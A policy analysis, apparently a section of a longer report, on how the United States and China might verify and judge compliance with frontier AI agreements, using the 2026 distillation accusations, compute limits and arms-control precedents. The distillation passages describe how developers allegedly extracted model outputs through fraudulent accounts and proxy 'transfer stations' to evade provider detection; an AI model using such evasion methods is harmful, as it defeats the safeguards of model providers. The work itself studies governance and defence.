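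On 24 November 2026, twelve authors from China, the United States and elsewhere published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the two countries might verify AI commitments. It discusses how to turn broad goals into specific claims that the other side can check, and compares verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It concludes that arrangements both countries could accept will need further testing and talks with the authorities and industry.

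Even with good access, a joint body would not settle every dispute. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. They see no equivalent for detecting in advance that an AI system will cause harm, and current methods of looking inside a model do not give results that all experts would accept. Inspectors could probably agree on how many operations a training run had used. But if the treaty prohibited "dangerous" models, they might divide much as American agencies did over Soviet nuclear tests. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but settled for limiting FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

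The proposal closest to the old joint commissions is a bilateral one from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group of American and Chinese representatives with several subgroups. Technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists would take part, and the two sides would consult and review incidents. The proposal is modeled on an existing forum where the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. The dialogue would deal more with accidents and alarms than with treaty violations, and it would have no independent judge.

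The table sets the draft agreement and the two verification reports beside the American and Russian practice.

| | Who collects the data | Who judges | Who can block | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Russian nuclear treaties | Each government | Each government | Either government, in the joint commission | The US compliance report |
| Scher and colleagues | The technical body, and the United States and China separately | The Executive Council or, if it is deadlocked, each party | Any Council member | A statement on each Protective Action |
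| Scher and Thiergart | International inspectors and the states themselves | Each government | A state that refuses access | Sensitive data stay protected |
| Baker and colleagues | States, through vetted devices, staff and intelligence | The states doing the verifying | Any party whose approval enforcement requires | Models, data and code stay confidential |

### What governments have asked for

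Some governments have raised the idea of a common body, but only in general terms. On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported it at its launch (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the European Commission (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

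Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the leaders called for mandatory safety testing, shared incident reports and a possible UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models. This is a political appeal, not a draft treaty. No government appears to have published a text that specifies who would decide whether a state had violated limits on AI development, or whether the accused state could block that decision.

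Private groups have put more work into calling for limits on AI than into proposing who would judge compliance. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN a year before the September 2026 meetings, asked for international limits on unacceptable AI risks. Its more than 300 prominent supporters include eleven former heads of state and ministers. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, responded to the 2026 meetings with a list of measures for every country to adopt on its own. Its president's *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) calls for licences for AI companies, legal liability, and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets. Under this approach, a national regulator would judge companies, including foreign ones, and no government would need to issue a finding against another.

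Neither the United States nor China joined the leaders' appeal, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026). In the UN debate on 22 September, the day after the appeal was launched, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre. The countries that signed could still set up an institution among themselves and test models sold in their own markets, but its inspectors would need permission from Washington or Beijing to enter American or Chinese data centres.

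## Whether states would judge AI violations for themselves

The draft agreement of November 2025 leaves the last word to each government because both members of its Council have a veto. A more general argument holds that any agreement between the United States and China would end up in the same place, whatever its text provided. It has five premises:

1. Rival powers will not accept a binding judge on a matter vital to their security.
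2. Each government will have evidence of its own.
3. That evidence will be too sensitive to share in full.
4. Legislatures will demand public findings.
5. A joint body will be too slow, or one side will block it.

If all five premises hold, each government would reach its own findings about the other's compliance and publish some of them, as the United States has done in arms control since 1984. The conclusion depends on some premises more than others. Governments that refuse an outside judge will judge violations themselves even when their evidence is poor, though their findings will be less reliable.

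Washington and Beijing have already had one public dispute of this kind over AI, about a practice called distillation.

### The distillation accusations of 2026

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the useful answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model. Developers in many countries use distillation, and it is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing systems.

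The companies made the first accusations. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported that others had distilled their models without permission, according to Lawfare. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

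The US government repeated the charge in April, when Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, blamed mostly China-based actors in a memo to federal agencies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July, US Commerce Department officials privately warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. According to a US official quoted by Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

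That summer US officials also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers had pointed to a lack of evidence. In response to the accusation, the Chinese commerce ministry said "it is understood" that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

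The most detailed accusation came on 8 September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

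*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) called the detail about each company "unusually specific". The agencies listed American models that the companies had used and the skills they were after. The agencies also described how the companies hid their requests by spreading them over several providers and sending them through a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". They criticized DeepSeek's well-known claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million for leaving out the cost of the distilled data.

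The reader still has to take these conclusions on trust. The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot contain no account records or traffic data, and they do not explain how anyone traced the requests to those companies. The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released only at the end of September 2025. This may be a drafting error and does not show that the campaign never happened, but it suggests that nobody checked the list very carefully.

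China replied the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson who called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li add that the agencies provided no evidence. In their account, the ministry did not answer the charges against any particular company.

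The ministry had a point about the legal basis. No treaty on AI applied, so the Chinese government had no obligation to violate, and neither side could take the matter to a commission. The terms of use that the companies allegedly broke are private contracts. Formally, the advisory was guidance to American companies on how to protect themselves. It was not even a finding of non-adherence as the US compliance report defines it, because China had made no political promise about distillation.

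Despite the public charge, teams from the two governments discussed AI within two weeks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and by 26 September the governments had agreed on the AI dialogue and the incident channel. But neither seems suited to pursuing an accusation. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. EconoTimes reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the channel to let each side promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models.

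### Accepting a judge

None of the US–Soviet or US–Russian nuclear treaties had a judge whose rulings were binding, and at the UN in September Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The best evidence that rivals might accept such a judge is the Chemical Weapons Convention. By joining it, the United States, Russia and China gave up any veto over inspections of suspected sites on their territory.

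Nobody knows how they would behave in a challenge inspection, because no party requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Nuclear safeguards are even weaker evidence, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full safeguards only from states without nuclear weapons, and the same three powers can veto Security Council action on any case that reaches it.

The United States has also rejected the authority of international courts it had once accepted. In 1984 the International Court of Justice ruled that it could hear Nicaragua's case against the United States over its support for the Contra rebels. The United States stopped taking part in the case and, in 1985, withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. It later blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since the end of 2019. A government willing to disable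 a court because of a dispute about tariffs is unlikely to obey rulings on frontier AI.

The Chemical Weapons Convention does support the more modest claim that rivals may accept inspectors they cannot veto, as long as the states themselves decide whether a country has broken the treaty. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could count chips and leave that decision to the states.

### What a government could find out alone

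Each government would have some evidence of its own, but possibly much less than governments had about missiles. Satellites could photograph the radar near Krasnoyarsk, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are used to train a prohibited model or to answer customers' questions.

Baker and colleagues break the task of verification into four questions:

- Did the developer produce its declared models in the way it claims?
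- Do those models have the properties that the rules require?
- Can the operators account for everything that known data centres have done?
- Is anyone hiding data centres or large numbers of scattered chips?

They think national intelligence could help with all four, through human sources, hacking and intercepted communications, but they call its effectiveness "unclear". They treat satellite images and open sources only as supplements to the main methods. Images would help most with the last question but could still miss the site. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 1,000 of them, with their servers and cooling, need little more than a megawatt, as much power as many factories use.

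Scher and Thiergart also expect hidden data centres to be hard to find. Several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train one model together over a network, so a violator would not need a conspicuous building. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips, because the supply chain is narrow and easier to watch. They doubt that measurements such as power use would reveal what the chips are doing if a government tried to disguise it.

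That leaves purchase records, intercepted messages and human sources. One engineer could expose a whole project, but Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and a government could keep the team small.

The distillation case makes it seem too easy for states to detect violations themselves. American companies could see the suspicious requests because the Chinese developers had to send them to American models. If a Chinese laboratory trained a prohibited model on its own chips with its own data, no American company would have a record of it.

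A government with thin evidence would probably not wait for someone else's verdict, especially if it thought the danger was extreme. It would be more likely to accuse others on weaker grounds, or to miss violations altogether. This is a strong argument for shared monitoring, but it does little to show that governments would give up the final judgment.

### Private companies and disputed definitions

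The missile treaties limited weapons that governments ordered and owned. Private companies do most AI development, so an accuser has to show both what a company did and why its government is responsible.

Under the general law of state responsibility, a government normally answers for a company's conduct only if it directed or controlled that conduct, or later adopted it as its own. "Government awareness" alone does not meet that test. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies' position is that Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it. Reuters likewise found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation without instructing companies to use American models.

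An agreement could make each government responsible for preventing violations on its territory. The parties would then argue about whether a government had tried hard enough, which is harder to judge than the number of missiles it has.

States would also argue about what the rules prohibit. DeepSeek counted the cost of training to reach its figure of $5.6 million, but the agencies wanted to include the cost of obtaining the data. States could disagree in the same way about what to count toward a limit on computation.

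Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but does not specify which computation counts towards the limit. A company uses 4 × 10²³ FLOP to have an existing model write practice problems and solutions, then 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train a new model on them. If generating the data counts, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the company has exceeded the limit. If it does not, the company is 20 per cent below the limit. Two governments could accept all these figures and still disagree in good faith about whether the company violated the treaty.

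Careful drafting would remove that dispute, but developers would keep inventing new methods. Some prohibitions also have no numerical threshold. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would restrict certain research into better algorithms and verify compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. A finding about research would therefore rest on what people had said and how someone interpreted their work.

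Political promises can be vaguer still. In the Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the two leaders agreed only that humans should always be involved in military AI decisions. "Involved" might mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that someone can switch the system off. Each government could therefore accuse the other of breaking the promise and be correct under its own interpretation.

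### Secret evidence and company records

Intelligence agencies would protect their sources in an AI dispute for the same reasons as in a missile dispute. They would also have to protect the methods that companies use to detect misuse. In the September advisory, the agencies recommended that American companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. This works only while the distiller cannot tell which accounts the company has caught, and the agencies believe that Chinese companies already check the answers for alterations. If the United States published its evidence, the accused companies might learn how to avoid detection.

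Still, much of the evidence in this case belonged to companies and was not a state secret. The missile disputes had no such source of evidence. Anthropic published its totals for accounts and exchanges more than six months before the advisory, and a company could also show its records to an auditor or a court.

Company evidence has its own problems, though. Beijing can easily dismiss Anthropic's figures because Anthropic competes with the developers it accused. Companies also decide for themselves who can test their models. Chen and Li cite a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic would not let Britain's AI Security Institute test its latest model before release. A joint body with Chinese members would presumably have even more trouble getting access, unless the law compelled companies to cooperate.

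Shared sensors would help more than disclosure. If both governments have examined the same sensor, neither has to reveal an intelligence source when it reports an alarming reading. But the sensors would be at declared sites, so a suspicion about a hidden site would still begin with secret intelligence, as the American case on the 9M729 missile did.

### Who would want a public finding

The claim that legislatures will demand public findings is based on the United States. Congress required the first compliance reports and has kept adding to the requirement, and the Senate demanded a separate report for New START. China's legislature does not press its government for such reports.

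China's government may still make public charges when it suits them, as it did in July over American distillation. But a charge that begins with "it is understood" gives outsiders almost nothing to check. Under an AI agreement, the United States might publish long reports while China issued short denials and countercharges. Readers would know much more about suspected Chinese violations than about suspected American ones, regardless of which side had cheated more.

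Congress might also be satisfied with less publicity than the premise implies. It already allows the administration to put sensitive material in classified annexes, and its intelligence committees routinely work in private. But an accusation can become public without any demand from a legislature. The April memo went to federal agencies and the September advisory was for companies, so neither was a report to Congress. Companies, officials and journalists all have reasons to publicise a suspected violation. It is therefore doubtful that legislatures would demand public accusations, but accusations would probably become public anyway.

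### A twelve-day training run and a yearly report

Critics say joint bodies are slow, but national findings can be slow too. Delay is a serious problem because of the size of the proposed limits.

In practice an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 16 of them complete 10²² FLOP in about a week. With 1,000 chips, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes:

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

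At the price that Scher and colleagues give for 2025, the chips would cost about $31 million.

Suppose a country carries out such a run just above the limit, and its rival follows the American schedule, publishing findings on 15 April for the previous calendar year. The finding would come three and a half months after a run at the end of December, or fifteen and a half months after one at the beginning of January. By then the same chips could have completed about nine more runs in the first case and almost forty in the second. These delays assume that the report is published on time, and the edition due in April 2026 has apparently not come out.

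By then the violator could also have copied the finished model to other sites, so shutting down the data centre would not undo the violation. The Krasnoyarsk radar, by contrast, took years to build, and the Soviet Union abandoned it before it worked.

The joint procedure in the draft agreement is far quicker than a yearly report. It allows up to five days for an explanation and 24 hours for opening a site. If the accuser noticed the run on its first day and the Council acted at once, inspectors would arrive around the sixth day, halfway through the run. If the accuser noticed it a week later, the inspectors would arrive after it had finished.

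National findings need not be yearly. But even the 15-day deadline in the 2017 law on the INF Treaty began only once the Director of National Intelligence had determined that a Russian activity was inconsistent with the treaty, and reaching that determination usually takes the most time.

The problem also depends on the compute limit. On the same 1,000 chips, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than three years. To finish sooner, a violator would need far more chips, which are easier to notice. With a limit as low as 10²⁴, states could not rely on a national report or a joint inquiry to stop a run in progress. Continuous monitoring might stop one, but only at sites inspectors know about.

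So the danger that one side will block the joint body is a better reason to prefer national judgment than slowness, which is a poor one. Russia halted the New START commission by not attending, and the draft agreement would let an accused Council member refuse an inspection. Negotiators could remove that right of refusal by making inspections automatic, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they cannot force a government to attend meetings or admit inspectors.

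### Rules for national findings

The United States and China would therefore probably each decide for themselves whether the other had violated the agreement. They could still agree on what each must do before and after announcing its decision.

The simplest rule would require a government to take its suspicion to the joint commission before publishing it. The World Trade Organization has a strict version, in which a member must ask for consultations and normally wait 60 days before it can request a panel. The Chemical Weapons Convention only encourages its members to consult each other first. The United States has often chosen to consult first, and Reagan noted in 1987 that it had already raised with Moscow every issue it had made public. A formal rule would matter most in cases like the 9M729 missile, which the treaty's joint commission did not discuss for about three years.

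The drawback is that the accused government gets a warning and time to hide the evidence. It could also refuse to meet, so the rule would need a deadline after which the accuser may publish anyway. New START allowed 45 days to hold a postponed session. By the figures above, that is long enough for nearly four training runs, so an AI agreement would need a deadline of a few days.

Requiring accusers to disclose a minimum of evidence would do more to discourage weak charges. Under the chemical convention, a government that requests a challenge inspection must provide the information behind its concern. The test ban treaty requires a request for an on-site inspection to include the estimated location and time of the event. Such details proved useful in February 2026, when the United States released the time and magnitude of the alleged Chinese test and seismologists elsewhere could look for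 the signal themselves.

For a training run, the minimum disclosure might be the site, the dates and an estimate of the computation. The accused government could then produce records for that period. Even these facts might expose an informant if only a few people knew the dates. A government that found a real violation but could not disclose them would have to keep quiet or break the rule.

Joint technical fact-finding would help most, because it could supply the evidence that each government lacks. The measurements that American scientists made at Semipalatinsk in 1988 are a good precedent. Washington afterward withdrew its charge about the 150-kiloton limit. Under an AI agreement, both countries might send technicians to count chips and rerun part of the recorded work.

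It is also the most burdensome of these rules. The technicians might learn commercial or military secrets, and rerunning the work requires a data centre that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The two countries would have to build it before the first dispute. Fact-finding fails if the accused government refuses access, although the refusal would at least be public.

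Requiring the accuser to publish the other side's reply next to its own finding would take very little effort. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does something similar when it circulates Iran's comments on its reports. Readers of the early American compliance reports seldom learned what evidence Moscow had offered in its defence, but they would have under this rule. A good version of the rule would require the accused state to answer each charge, which the Chinese ministry did not do in September.

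A published denial is hard to take back. The Soviet Union spent years defending its false account of the Krasnoyarsk radar, and Gorbachev inherited the embarrassment. A government might find it easier to correct a private explanation, so its first reply should probably stay confidential within the commission, and only the final one should be public.

A delay between the finding and the response would give the accused government time to comply and the accuser time to discover a mistake. The ABM and INF treaties required six months' notice of withdrawal, and a state must normally give notice and offer to negotiate before it takes countermeasures. But six months would be enough time for about fifteen more of the twelve-day runs. The law on countermeasures has an exception for urgent cases, but a government that believed superintelligence was close would claim that every case was urgent.

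A more practical rule would make the delay depend on whether the accuser can reverse its response. A government could stop sharing data or suspend chip exports immediately, since it can resume both if it turns out to be wrong. It would have to wait before sabotaging or bombing a data centre. Governments might well ignore the rule in a crisis, but they would at least know what their rivals and allies expected.

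Procedural rules, such as requiring a government to ask for a meeting before it publishes a charge, need a judge less than the limits on training do. Two governments may disagree for years about whether a model is illegal, but they can hardly disagree about whether one of them asked for a meeting first.

Congress could adopt some of them without a treaty. American law already requires the compliance report to describe efforts to resolve each issue. An amendment could also require the date the United States raised the issue, a summary of the other government's answer, and a list of the evidence the United States had given that government. China would not have to do the same, but outsiders would find it easier to judge an American finding.
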